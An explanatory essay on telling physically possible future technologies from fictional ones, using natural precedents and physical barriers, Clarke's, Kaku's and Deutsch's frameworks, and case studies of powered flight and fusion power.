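# Telling physically plausible future technologies from fictional ones: natural precedents, physical barriers and science fiction

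## The criterion: natural precedents, physical barriers and the cases between them

Technology forecasters try to work out which machines people could build, how well they would work and when they might arrive. Many proposed devices have no prototype to test and no sales record to extrapolate from, so forecasters often ask two questions instead. Does nature already contain something that does what the device would do? Does a known law of physics forbid the device?

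A machine that thinks as well as a person has a natural precedent, because human brains think and consist of ordinary matter. No organism works like a small factory that builds products out of diamond by placing molecules one at a time, but nobody has found a law that forbids such a factory. Nothing in nature is known to carry a passenger into the past, and there appear to be physical reasons why a machine couldn't, though physicists have not settled how strong those reasons are.

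### Precedents, barriers and the middle class

The brain is a natural precedent, or existence proof, for thinking. Since something in nature already performs the function, physical law must permit it. This is unusually strong evidence because it covers laws that nobody has discovered yet, while a check against textbook physics covers only the known ones. Deutsch (2012) pointed out in *Constructor Theory* that physics as usually practised can show that a task is impossible, but cannot show that one is possible until somebody has designed a device that performs it. A natural precedent can show this without such a design.

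The diamond factory is permitted but unprecedented, since no known law forbids it and nothing in nature does what it would do. A missing precedent is weak evidence of a barrier. Deutsch notes that the parts of a car could in principle come together through random thermal motion, but this happens at a minute rate and rusting happens much faster. No car has ever assembled itself in nature, yet factories make them. Because no existing example proves that a permitted but unprecedented machine is possible, the case for it has to come from calculation. One way to make that case is exploratory engineering, the engineer K. Eric Drexler's term for using known physics and wide safety margins to analyse devices that nobody can yet build.

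The remaining class contains machines that a physical barrier seems to block. A physical barrier is a well-tested law, or a theorem derived from such laws, that rules out a function or limits its performance. Perpetual motion is the standard example, and Deutsch uses it to distinguish two explanations of why a machine fails. One is that the axle exerts too little torque on the wheel, and the other is that the machine would violate the conservation of energy. Both can be true, but an inventor who understood only the first might spend years trying to improve the axle, because that explanation does not rule out other designs.

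A physical law can also require a minimum amount of energy for a task without forbidding it. Suppose the task is to turn a mass *m* of hydrogen into a larger mass *M* of gold, using an energy supply *E*. Relativity makes this impossible whenever *E* < (*M* − *m*)*c*², where *c* is the speed of light. Making 1 kilogram of gold from 0.9 kilograms of hydrogen would take at least 9 × 10¹⁵ joules, about 2.5 terawatt-hours, whatever equipment is used. Whether a task is possible therefore depends on what inputs its description allows.

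An apparent barrier is an argument for impossibility that rests on unproven assumptions or unsettled physics. It is weaker than a physical barrier, but can look the same to people who accept the argument. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke gave an example in a 1962 chapter that the Fabius Maximus website reprinted in 2017 as *Arthur C. Clarke*. He imagined telling a physicist of about 1890 that two lumps of uranium 235 do nothing while they are apart, but release as much energy as ten thousand tons of coal when someone brings them together quickly. The physicist would have answered that energy has to come from somewhere and gone through the known sources: chemical reactions, batteries, springs, compressed gas and flywheels. Conservation of energy still holds, but the physicist would have wrongly assumed that the list of sources was complete.

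The time machine belongs with the apparent barriers for now. General relativity has solutions that contain closed timelike curves, which are paths through spacetime that lead back to their own past, but nobody knows whether a deeper theory would still allow them.

### From logical possibility to a date

People use "possible" to make at least five different claims, and much disagreement about future technology comes from switching between them.

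The weakest claim is logical possibility, which requires only that the description make sense. *What Is Ultimately Possible in Physics?* (Wolfram, 2009) gives the example of building a universe in which 2 + 2 = 5, which fails whatever the laws of nature are. Physical possibility also requires that the actual laws of nature permit the technology. Engineering feasibility further requires a sequence of buildable steps from present tools to the finished machine. The English mathematician Charles Babbage had the principles of automatic computing by 1819, according to Clarke, but could not finish his analytical engine because nobody could yet cut gears precisely enough. A dozen years after Babbage's death, his biographer predicted that the engine would remain a theoretical possibility forever. Electronic computers working on the same principles arrived in the 1940s.

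Affordability is also separate from physical possibility. The early advocates of space flight were right about the physics, but Clarke, who was one of them, admits in the introduction to *Profiles of the Future* (1962; excerpted in Arsov's *Quotes*, 2025) that they underestimated the cost. He writes that if they had known in the 1930s that it would take billions of dollars, they would have given up, because nobody then could have believed that such sums would ever be available.

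The last question is when a technology will arrive. Clarke avoided giving dates in the book ("My only concern is with what, not with when"), and his record elsewhere suggests that this was wise. In a novel he wrote in 1947, he put the first Moon landing in 1978, nine years too late. In a talk at about the time of the real landings, he said that ultra-intelligent machines would probably exist by 2001, which proved too early. Neither error bears on whether the technology was possible.

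The chance that a technology exists by some year *T* can be split along the same lines:

P(built by year *T*) = P(permitted by physics) × P(a route exists and is found, given permitted) × P(completed by *T*, given a route)

The product is exact because each event requires the one before it. Completing a machine requires a route to it, and a route can exist only if physics allows the machine. Cost mostly affects the last factor, because nobody finishes a route they can't afford.

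A natural precedent bears mainly on the first factor, whether physics permits the machine. It lends some support to the second, since nature got there by some path, but evolution reached the brain through a very long history of selection, and an engineer needs a path that starts from present tools. The precedent raises the total more when the physics was more in doubt. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives the second factor 0.5 and the third 0.2. If she was already 95 per cent sure that physics permits the machine, a perfect natural precedent raises her total from 9.5 per cent to 10. If she had given the physics only a 20 per cent chance, the same precedent raises the total from 2 per cent to 10. A forecast of 10 per cent can therefore be reasonable even for a machine that certainly violates no physical law.

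A natural precedent also supports only the function it performs. The difference between that function and what the proposed technology would do is a scope gap, which can be wide even when the two share a name. Physics World's *Mission impossible*, a review of a book by the physicist Michio Kaku, notes that experimenters have teleported photons and whole atoms across hundreds of metres, but that Kaku remains ambivalent about teleporting large objects. The review makes a similar point about the negative energy of the Casimir effect, a quantum force that operates only over microscopic distances, which seems to rule out using it to drive a crewed spaceship. Both effects are real at small scales, but most of what the fiction promises depends on achieving them at much larger ones.

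### Clarke's two failures

Clarke studied confident people who had been wrong and sorted their mistakes into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, a forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot see that they lead to an unwelcome conclusion. Clarke's most famous examples come from aviation and rocketry, but the electric light is another. When Edison announced in 1878 that he was working on an incandescent lamp, gas shares fell and the British Parliament set up a committee. Distinguished witnesses told it that his ideas did not deserve the attention of practical or scientific men. Sir William Preece, engineer-in-chief of the Post Office, called the subdivision of electric light an illusion.

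A failure of imagination is more forgivable. The forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for vital ones that are still undiscovered. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that astronomers could never learn the chemical composition of the heavenly bodies. Within half a century of his death, studying that composition with the spectroscope was a large part of their work. Ernest Rutherford, who did more than anyone to reveal the structure of the atom, made fun of people who expected to harness its energy. He did not foresee a nuclear reaction that would release more energy than it took to start. The first chain reaction ran in Chicago five years after he died.

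In the terms above, a failure of nerve puts a permitted machine among the blocked ones although the known physics already clears it, and a failure of imagination takes an apparent barrier for a physical one. (Clarke was not strict about his own labels. In the talk he called it a failure of imagination when the same Post Office engineer saw no use for the telephone in a country with plenty of messenger boys, which is a mistake about demand.)

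Clarke drew what became known as his first law from these cases. It holds that an eminent, elderly scientist (in physics, one over thirty) is almost certainly right to call something possible and very probably wrong to call something impossible.

Clarke's first law contains a sound idea. Showing that something is possible takes only one way of doing it, while showing that it is impossible means excluding every way, including those that depend on undiscovered facts. But Clarke collected failed verdicts of impossibility and did not count the correct ones, so his examples cannot support "very probably". Patent examiners who reject perpetual motion machines, for example, are probably right. Clarke knew this, since his passage on Edison contrasts the light bulb with perpetual motion, which he treats as a wild dream. The law also focuses on who gives the verdict, but it is more useful to know what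 the verdict is based on. One based on a conservation law deserves much more trust than one based on a list of known energy sources, whatever the speaker's age.

### Kaku's three classes

Kaku, who teaches theoretical physics at the City University of New York, proposed a more systematic classification in *Physics of the Impossible* (2008). Lippincott describes its three classes in *Theories of possibility*, a review for the Los Angeles Times. Class I contains technologies that might be possible this century, including teleportation, antimatter engines, invisibility and certain forms of telepathy and psychokinesis. Class II contains those that may take millennia to millions of years, including time machines and travel through wormholes. Class III contains only perpetual motion machines and precognition. Kaku says that if either proved possible, our understanding of physics would have to shift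 fundamentally.

Kaku therefore puts time travel in the middle class, with the technologies of the very distant future, although readers might expect to find it among the things that contradict known physics. His choice is defensible as a judgment about the physics, since the barrier is an apparent one. But according to Penguin Random House's description of the book, Kaku ranks technologies by when they might be achieved, and such a ranking combines the first factor of the decomposition with the last. The laws of physics may not allow a time machine, in which case a million years of engineering will not help. They do allow an antimatter engine, but its cost could delay it for more than a century. A reader who sees "Class II" learns that a technology is remote, but not whether the physics or the work required makes it so.

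Kaku and Clarke also disagree about dates. Clarke was reluctant to give them, but he wrote that at the present rate of progress he could not imagine any feat that would take more than a hundred years, if people could achieve it at all. On that view Class II is empty, because everything in it either belongs in Class I or is impossible. Neither man had much evidence. Clarke was extrapolating from a few decades of unusually fast progress, and nobody has a track record of forecasting over a million years.

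### Deutsch's dichotomy

Deutsch's scheme is the simplest and the most ambitious. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he divides all conceivable physical transformations into those that the laws of nature forbid and those that are "achievable, given the right knowledge", with nothing in between (quoted in Eliason, *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*). He says of a fusion reactor, for instance, that if no law forbids it, then it can only be a matter of knowing how (quoted in Sivers, *The Beginning of Infinity*).

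He gives the argument most carefully in *Constructor Theory*. A constructor is anything that can bring about a transformation and remain able to do it again, such as a catalyst, a factory or a living cell. A task is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately a device could perform it or how long the device could keep its ability to do so. *Constructor theory of time* (2025) still uses much the same definition. If nothing ever performs a certain task, that may be an accident, in which case the task is still possible, or there may be an obstacle. Deutsch calls the obstacle parochial if it is only that people lack the knowledge or the wealth, since other people could overcome it. An obstacle that would remain whatever anyone knew is a law of nature, because the statement that it always remains is a universal truth about what can happen in the world.

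Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* considers the complaint that this is a tautology: we can solve a problem if we know how to solve it. It answers that the claim has content because it says the laws of physics are the only barriers. I think this answer holds, although the claim then depends heavily on how much "law" covers. Deutsch counts a task as impossible if the laws would allow a device for it to go on existing but would not allow anyone to construct the device from naturally occurring materials. His "possible" therefore already includes part of the second factor, the existence of a route, but not whether anyone finds it.

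The practical objection is to that omission. Babbage's engine was achievable given the right knowledge, but Babbage died without that knowledge. Deutsch's wording makes some allowance for limits, because the passage in the book describes a transformation performed "in a given time with given resources", so crossing the galaxy in a week and crossing it in a million years are different tasks. But the given time excludes the search for the knowledge, which may take ten years or ten thousand, or may stop when the money runs out. Constructor theorists accept this. *Constructor Theory of Probability* (2015) states that calling a task possible does not imply that it will happen, since nobody may ever build the constructor. The dichotomy therefore survives the objection, but it is almost no help to a forecaster who wants to estimate the second and third factors.

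A harder version of the objection is that some of the knowledge may be permanently beyond us. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* argues that natural selection designed humans to reproduce, not to understand black holes. It cites the astronomer Martin Rees's remark that chimpanzees cannot understand quantum mechanics, and adds that most physicists cannot really understand it either. Deutsch rejects the premise. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, an interview with Horgan, he says that nothing except the laws of physics can be an insurmountable obstacle to creating knowledge. The quantum example is weak support for the objection, since physicists who find the theory baffling still use it to make extremely accurate predictions, which are often enough for an engineer. But nobody has shown that human understanding has no limit,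 so the general worry remains.

Wolfram objects that in many systems the only way to learn what happens is to follow every step of the computation. To find out whether large wormholes are possible, someone might have to check configurations of matter one by one to see whether any of them develops into a wormhole. In an infinite universe the question could be formally undecidable, meaning that no finite procedure settles it. Deutsch can reply that the limits of computation themselves follow from physical law, a view he defends, so such a case still falls on one side of his line or the other. He may well be right, but nobody could locate that line, even if they knew the complete laws.

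Deutsch's dichotomy concerns the true laws of physics, but forecasters have only the current ones, which by his own philosophy are likely to contain errors. Barnum (2012), reviewing *The Beginning of Infinity* for Physics Today, says that this fallibilism undermines some of Deutsch's more sweeping conclusions. Barnum had the quantum multiverse in mind, but the point applies to forecasting too. "No known law forbids it" describes only the current state of physics, so the first factor remains below 1 when there is no natural example.

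Deutsch says that disputes over which technologies are possible have so far had more to do with the participants' intuitions than with science. His examples include controlled fusion, molecular assemblers, universal quantum computers and the end of ageing, as well as older disputes over nuclear power and aeroplanes.

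## Powered flight: what birds proved

Nineteenth-century inventors who wanted to build a flying machine had a natural precedent in birds, which are heavier than air and can fly. T. W. Mather (1885), in *Flying-Machines*, reviewed many failed designs and still concluded that birds "completely refute" people who call a successful machine impossible. Simon Newcomb, one of the most respected astronomers in the United States, rejected that inference. "The example of the bird does not prove that man can fly," he wrote in an essay reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906).

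Newcomb was right on this narrow point. Birds prove that physical law permits heavier-than-air flight, but he knew of no flying bird as heavy as a man. He went on to argue that nobody could build a flying machine able to carry a man with known materials and engines, but the Wright brothers flew one eight weeks after the essay first appeared.

### Newcomb's argument

Newcomb made his case in two articles, "Is the Airship Coming?" in *McClure's Magazine* in September 1901 and "The Outlook for the Flying-Machine" in *The Independent* on 22 October 1903. The second appeared soon after a failed trial by Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution. The 1906 reprint combines passages from both.

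Newcomb began with the differences between a bird and an aircraft. Unlike a bird, an aircraft has no brain of its own and must carry a pilot, who adds about 150 pounds of dead weight. A bird's muscles also respond instantly to its nerves, and Newcomb thought steam engines and electric batteries were crude substitutes for them.

Newcomb's main argument was the square-cube law. When an inventor doubles every dimension of a machine, its weight rises eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square foot of wing has to support twice as much. The engine's power rises more than fourfold but less than eightfold. Newcomb inferred that the smallest possible flying machine would be the first to succeed. He thought nature confirmed this, because small insects are the most numerous flyers and the largest flyer, the condor, reportedly struggles to fly after a heavy meal. A newspaper digest of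 the 1903 essay, *The Prospects for Flying*, shows that the law was already in the original version.

In 1901 Newcomb expected a watchmaker to build the first successful flying machine, which would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought carrying a man would require something like a metal sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick, as stiff as a board and weighing no more than a ton.

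He also worried about landing, since only speed keeps an aeroplane up and he could not see how a pilot moving at several hundred feet per second could ever stop. He added that an aeroplane would fall if its engine failed, whereas a steamship would still float.

Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a designer could get around the square-cube law by making a large machine resemble many small ones joined together. Newcomb accepted this and said that his law applied only to machines "on the same model". He asked how anyone would combine the forces of ten thousand small flyers, but did not show that it was impossible. His law therefore did not support his conclusion that "no possible combination of known substances", machines and forces could carry men long distances through the air, because it covered only the enlargement of a single design.

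### What the square-cube law implies

Newcomb's geometry is correct, but he treated the lift from each square foot of wing as fixed. It rises with the square of the speed, so a larger machine can make up for its smaller share of wing by flying faster. The lift on a wing is

L = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, *v* the speed, *S* the wing area and *C* a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. In level flight the lift equals the weight. If a designer enlarges a machine without changing its shape, its weight grows as length cubed and *S* grows as length squared, so *v*² has to grow in proportion to length. Speed therefore grows as the square root of length, or as mass to the power 1/6. A machine twice as long has to fly about 41 per cent faster.

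The power needed is drag multiplied by speed. For machines of the same shape, drag stays roughly the same fraction of weight, which gives

P/m = gv ÷ (lift/drag)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Power per kilogram therefore also grows as mass to the power 1/6.

A large swan weighs about 12 kilograms. The Wrights' 1903 Flyer weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot, or 28 times as much. A swan enlarged to the Flyer's mass would have to fly about 1.7 times as fast as a real one (the sixth root of 28) and use about 1.7 times as much power per kilogram. If, for illustration, the real swan cruises at 20 metres per second and its lift is 12 to 15 times its drag, it needs 13 to 16 watts per kilogram, and the enlarged one needs roughly 23 to 28. The Flyer's engine produced about 12 horsepower, or 26 watts per kilogram of aircraft and pilot.

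The law limits the size of any one design because the power needed per kilogram rises with mass, while the power that a given type of engine or muscle supplies per kilogram does not. But a better engine that doubles the available power per kilogram raises the maximum mass by a factor of 2⁶, or 64, provided the structure can take the load.

That proviso was Newcomb's best remaining point, since he noted that thinning a large machine's wings to save weight would also weaken them. The Wrights changed the model by putting two thin cloth-covered wings one above the other and joining them with struts and diagonal wires, which made a light, stiff truss. The Flyer had about 510 square feet of wing, or 0.68 square feet per pound. In Mather's table, a vulture has 0.82 and an Australian crane 0.41. The Flyer therefore had about as much wing for its weight as a large bird, whereas enlarging a swan to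 the Flyer's weight without changing its shape would have cut its wing area per pound to a third.

The Flyer's large wings let it fly at about 45 feet per second. Newcomb arrived at several hundred feet per second because he imagined a plane only ten feet square. Even that small plane could have carried the Flyer's whole weight at about 100 feet per second, if it met the air at the same angle and had the same lifting quality. His metal sheet, by contrast, was too large, with more than eight times the area of the Flyer's wings.

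Newcomb was more accurate about airships. A balloon's lift grows with its volume while its air resistance grows only with its surface, so the law favours large ones. He suggested a rigid airship at least 200 feet across and 800 feet long, and within a decade passengers were travelling in large rigid airships.

### What birds left open and where they misled

Birds showed that a wing can support a body heavier than air and that a flyer can stay balanced in moving air. Their flight was evidence of what was possible even when nobody could explain it. Mather could not understand how an albatross circled for hours without flapping, since he thought the wind should carry it away like a kite with a broken string.

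Birds did not show that a machine could be strong and light enough to carry a person, that an engine could replace muscle, or how to control a machine in flight. *The Wright Brothers*, a history chapter, quotes Wilbur Wright's observation that birds balance so well that people watching them cannot see the skill. He compared learning to fly with learning to ride a difficult horse, which few people can do just by watching.

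Flapping was the most misleading feature. A bird's wings both hold it up and drive it forward, and for centuries inventors tried to build ornithopters, machines that do both with beating wings. Mather warned against this, pointing out that a screw propeller drives a ship far more efficiently than any fish's tail would, and that nobody would design a steam wagon by imitating a horse. Flapping worked for birds, but it was not necessarily the best method for a machine or the easiest to build.

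Newcomb made a related mistake when he treated the lack of artificial muscle as an obstacle, since an aeroplane with fixed wings and a propeller does not need muscle. Mather himself insisted that a machine should lift itself straight off the ground, and mocked designs that needed a running start. He calculated that a 600-pound machine would need at least 18 horsepower to rise vertically, but only about 7.5 to hold its place in a wind of 23 miles per hour. The Flyer took off by running along a rail into a strong wind, so it never needed the power to rise vertically.

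### The route from Cayley to the Wrights

According to History of Information, the English baronet George Cayley separated the wing's two jobs in 1799, when he designed a machine with fixed wings for lift and paddles for propulsion. *On Aerial Navigation* (Cayley, 1809) defined the whole problem of flight as using power against the air's resistance to make a surface support a given weight. This turned flight into a calculation of surface, weight, speed and thrust.

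Cayley found that a rook has about one square foot of wing per pound and skims at about 34.5 feet per second. From these measurements he calculated that a 200-pound machine with 200 square feet of wing, tilted at six degrees and moving at 35 feet per second, would stay up if something pulled it forward with a force of 21 pounds. The force is small because the air pushes at right angles to the wing, and at six degrees the backward part of that push is only about a tenth of the upward part. A cord or any other source of thrust could provide the pull. Supplying it at that speed takes about 1.3 horsepower, although Cayley left out the air resistance of the machine's body.

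Cayley was less careful with another precedent. Newspapers had reported that a Viennese watchmaker named Degen had raised himself into the air with mechanical wings, and Cayley took this as sufficient proof that a man could fly by his own strength. The newspapers had left out that a balloon was carrying most of Degen's weight.

Scaling the various estimates to the Flyer's weight of about 750 pounds gives these figures:

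| Basis | Horsepower for 750 pounds |
|---|---|
| Cayley, drag of the wings only | 5 |
| Mather, holding position in a 23 mph wind | 9 |
| Swan enlarged to the Flyer's mass | 10 to 13 |
| Mather, rising straight up | at least 22 |
| The Flyer's engine | 12 |

The estimates are rough, and most leave out propeller losses, but none of those for forward flight requires a new force of nature. Cayley saw that the missing part was an engine with more power for its weight than muscle. He estimated that a suitable steam engine would weigh up to 100 pounds per horsepower, excluding coal and water, and he mentioned an engine burning oil of tar that might weigh 50. The Wrights' petrol engine weighed about 15 pounds per horsepower.

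By the time Newcomb wrote, lift and power were no longer the main difficulty. In September 1901, the month of Newcomb's first essay, Wilbur Wright told an audience of engineers in a lecture published as *Some Aeronautical Experiments* that people already knew how to build adequate wings and engines. He cited the inventor Hiram Maxim's 8,000-pound machine, which had lifted itself in the 1890s but crashed because its operators could not balance and steer it. Wright took the crash as a sign that the remaining problem was control. Newcomb also knew of the machine, but he took Maxim's failure to continue as a sign that the difficulties were insurmountable. The engineer Octave Chanute had made a judgment similar to Wright's in *Aeroplanes* (1893), calling equilibrium perhaps the most important problem of all.

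The Wrights therefore worked on control first. Wilbur had noticed that buzzards regain their balance by twisting their wing tips, so the brothers built gliders whose wings the pilot could twist with cables. Their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated from published tables. That autumn they built a wind tunnel, measured lift and drag on many small model wings, and used the results to design a better glider for 1902. They gave it a movable rudder and practised on it for hundreds of glides. They added an engine and propellers only after this practice, and they designed the propellers as rotating wings. On 17 December 1903 the Flyer made four flights, the longest of which covered 852 feet in 59 seconds.

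### How much Newcomb ruled out

Clarke (1962), in *Hazards of Prophecy*, made Newcomb a leading example of a failure of nerve. Much of Newcomb's wording supports the defence that he doubted only flight with the materials and engines of his day. In 1901 he declined to give a yes or no answer on flight, and wrote that carrying even one man required "some new metal or some new force". *Simon Newcomb Quotes*, from Today in Science History, quotes the 1903 essay, in which he thought it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would see natural forces that let people fly between continents. The same page lists his supposed remark that flight was "unpractical and insignificant", but notes that nobody has given a source for it.

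Newcomb grew less cautious after the Wrights flew, although few people had yet seen them do it. In the 1906 reprint, "quite likely" became "not impossible". In 1903 he also compared flight with squaring the circle, but added that he did not claim this was a necessary conclusion from past experience. The reprint includes the comparison without that disclaimer.

The defence also fails because the Wrights disproved the limited claim itself. Newcomb had asked for a material a hundred times as strong as steel, together with an unsuspected force or a way to reverse gravity. The Wrights built the Flyer from wood, cloth, wire and bicycle chain, and powered it with a petrol engine.

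The flight of 852 feet did not strictly disprove Newcomb's claim about "long distances", but later flights soon did. The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908) reported that he still did not share the public's belief in great practical progress. Clarke adds, without giving a source, that Newcomb eventually accepted that an aeroplane might carry a pilot, but not a passenger as well. A few years later, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted his old verdict beside news of a flight between those two cities.

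In the same essay, Newcomb also dismissed as impossible a balloon made by pumping the air out of a thin, hollow shell, because no known substance would resist the pressure. That verdict has held up better, as nobody has yet built such a balloon that flies. He knew the load and could compare it with the strength of real materials. For the aeroplane, he wrote in 1901 that experiments made it possible to compute the wing needed for a given weight and to form some idea of the engine power, but he didn't do that calculation in either essay for a complete machine with a man on board.

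## Fusion power: what the Sun proved

Nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. Astronomers suspected more than a century ago that it powers the Sun, and physicists have since confirmed it. Governments have worked on fusion power since the 1950s, but no fusion plant sells electricity.

### Eddington's inference

In 1920 the standard theory was that the Sun shone by slowly shrinking, which turned gravitational energy into heat. Lord Kelvin had shown that this could have gone on for only about 20 million years, much less time than geologists needed for the Earth's history. His limit held only if physicists already knew every energy source, the same assumption that misled Clarke's imaginary physicist of 1890.

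In *The Internal Constitution of the Stars* (1920), the British astronomer Arthur Eddington called the contraction theory "an unburied corpse". Some of his best evidence came from the pulsating star Delta Cephei. If contraction powered it, its period should have shortened by about 40 seconds a year, but observations since 1785 showed that it had shortened by at most about a tenth of a second a year.

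Eddington found a better energy source in laboratory measurements by the chemist and physicist Francis Aston, which showed that a helium atom has about 1 part in 120 less mass than the four hydrogen atoms needed to make it. The missing mass must leave as energy, about 7.5 × 10¹⁴ joules per kilogram of hydrogen. Eddington calculated that this would give a star enough energy if hydrogen made up 5 per cent of its mass at the start. In the Sun, that much hydrogen would last about 6 billion years at the present output. He added that the dream of controlling such energy for the well-being of the human race, "or for its suicide", was now a little nearer.

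Critics objected that the stars were too cool for hydrogen to fuse. Eddington replied in his 1926 book, *The internal constitution of the stars*, that the helium people handle must have formed at some time and place, and told the critics to "go and find a hotter place". He was using helium as an existence proof against the theory of his day, and he was right. Classical physics implied that hydrogen nuclei would repel each other too strongly to fuse, but within a few years physicists realised that quantum tunnelling lets some of them fuse anyway. Detectors on Earth have since picked up neutrinos from the Sun's fusion reactions.

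### Why the Sun is a poor blueprint

The first step of fusion in the Sun is extremely slow. Two protons have to merge while one of them turns into a neutron, which takes billions of years for an average proton in the core. Even at its centre, the Sun releases only a few hundred watts per cubic metre, less than a human body gives off per cubic metre. At that rate, a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat would need nearly two million cubic metres of plasma, which is gas so hot that electrons have come loose from its atoms. ITER, the international experimental reactor under construction in France, is supposed to produce the same amount of heat from about 840 cubic metres.

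The Sun can shine with such a weak source because it is enormous and loses heat slowly. Eddington compared a star to a sieve in which radiation may wander for hundreds of years before it escapes. The Sun stores enough heat to shine at its present rate for roughly 20 million years. Gravity holds the hot gas together without any supply of energy, but only because the Sun has the mass of a star.

Reactor designers therefore use different fuel and a different way of holding it. Most plan to fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. This reaction is far faster because no proton has to turn into a neutron. It produces a helium nucleus and a fast neutron, which carries four-fifths of the energy. In magnetic confinement, magnetic fields keep the plasma away from the walls, usually in a doughnut-shaped chamber called a tokamak. In inertial confinement, lasers or other drivers crush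 a small amount of fuel so quickly that much of it can fuse before it flies apart.

The Sun proves that fusion can release energy, but not that a plasma small enough to fit in a building can do so at a useful rate.

### The Lawson criterion

In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out the conditions a useful fusion reactor would have to meet. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) explains his analysis and extends it to include heat leaking out of the plasma.

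In a deuterium–tritium plasma the neutrons escape, so only the helium nuclei keep the fuel hot. The plasma loses heat when its electrons radiate X-rays as they swerve past nuclei, and when heat leaks out to the surroundings. Fusion and X-ray emission both depend on particles meeting, so both increase with the square of the density, and their ratio depends on temperature rather than density. As the plasma gets hotter, the helium heating overtakes the radiation at about 50 million degrees.

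The leak depends on the energy confinement time τ, which is how long the plasma would take to leak as much heat as it contains. The stored heat grows only in proportion to the density *n*, while fusion heating grows with its square. A denser plasma can therefore keep itself hot with a shorter confinement time. The helium heating balances both losses when

¼*n*²⟨σv⟩ε = *Cn*²√*T* + 3*nT*/τ

where *T* is the temperature, ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature, ε is the energy of each helium nucleus and *C* is a constant. Dividing by *n* and rearranging gives

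*n*τ = 3*T* ÷ (¼⟨σv⟩ε − *C*√*T*)

The right-hand side depends only on temperature. Multiplying both sides by *T* gives the triple product *nT*τ of density, temperature and confinement time. At ignition, the plasma needs no outside heating. For deuterium and tritium, this requires a triple product of at least 2.9 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³. This minimum occurs at 14 keV, about 160 million degrees, or ten times as hot as the centre of the Sun.

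A magnetic machine might hold 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, far fewer than the molecules in the same volume of air, and would then need to confine them for about two seconds. Releasing as much fusion energy as the plasma absorbs from outside takes only about a sixth of the ignition value. Deuterium alone, which would spare engineers from making tritium, needs nearly forty times as much, even if its reaction products also burn.

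A high triple product is not enough for breakeven if the fuel is at the wrong temperature. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) gives the example of MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Its triple product passed 10²¹, but at 2.6 keV the fuel was too cold to break even.

### The hydrogen bomb as a second precedent

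On 1 November 1952 the United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen bomb, on Enewetak Atoll in the Pacific. It exploded with the force of about ten million tons of TNT, although much of the energy came from uranium fission. The test showed that people could release fusion energy on a large scale without the gravity of a star.

The bomb was also an incomplete precedent for a fusion power station. It used a fission bomb to compress and heat the fusion fuel, and a fission bomb cannot be made small enough for an ordinary power station. It also released as much energy in an instant as a one-gigawatt plant produces in more than a year. In the 1970s, researchers at Los Alamos studied a plant that would explode small bombs in an underground cavity and use the heat to generate electricity, but nobody built one.

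### What the machines have achieved

On 5 December 2022, the National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California ran the first controlled experiment to release more fusion energy than it delivered to its target. It fired 192 laser beams into a small metal enclosure, and X-rays from the enclosure's inner walls crushed a fuel capsule. According to Osolin (2024), 2.05 megajoules of laser light produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. In a slide from *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF*, the Livermore physicist Kritcher (2023) concludes that nothing fundamental prevents a gain above 1 in a controlled laboratory experiment. The result provided much of the evidence about controlled fusion that the hydrogen bomb could not.

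NIF's record is still a shot from April 2025, which produced 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, a gain of 4.13. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Achieving Fusion Ignition* lists an eleventh successful shot on 20 June 2026, which produced 7.9 megajoules.

These gains are calculated using only the laser energy that reaches the target. Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* puts the electricity drawn from the grid at about 300 megajoules per shot, so even the record shot returned less than 3 per cent of that energy, in the form of heat. A power plant that used an equally inefficient laser and turned 40 per cent of its heat into electricity would need a gain of about 360 just to run the laser. With a laser that was 10 per cent efficient, it would need a gain of 24. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that a practical inertial plant would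 probably need a gain of at least 100. It would also have to fire 5 to 20 times a second, according to OKDiario's *California fires the world’s largest energy laser at a target*.

Magnetic machines have produced more energy per experiment but lower gains. The Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in England, released 69 megajoules in a single experiment during its final deuterium–tritium campaign in 2023. Heating took nearly three times as much energy, so the gain was 0.37. JET had reached 0.64 in 1997, still the highest gain for any tokamak in Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 update. Its later campaigns were designed to produce long pulses and prepare for ITER rather than to raise the gain.

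ITER aims to produce 500 megawatts of fusion heat from 50 megawatts of heating, a gain of 10, for at least 400 seconds. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reports that the site may need another 300 megawatts of electricity while it operates. ITER will not generate electricity, and even a power station that converted 40 per cent of its fusion heat into electricity would produce only 200 megawatts.

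By October 2026 all nine sections of ITER's vacuum vessel had reached the site. Workers had installed six of them by the end of July, the sixth almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). Under the current schedule, from ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024), research starts in 2034, the machine reaches full magnetic energy in 2036, and deuterium–tritium operation begins in 2039.

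### Forecasts that failed

In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. NIF's first shot with a gain above 1 came 67 years later. In 1980 the US Congress passed a law calling for a demonstration fusion plant at the turn of the century, but nobody built one.

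Forecasts for individual machines have been wrong too. Livermore finished NIF in 2009 and planned to reach ignition by 2012, but didn't reach it until 2022. ITER's first plasma was originally due in 2018. In 2016 the project moved it to 2025, nine years away, and in 2024 it moved the start of operation to 2034, ten years away.

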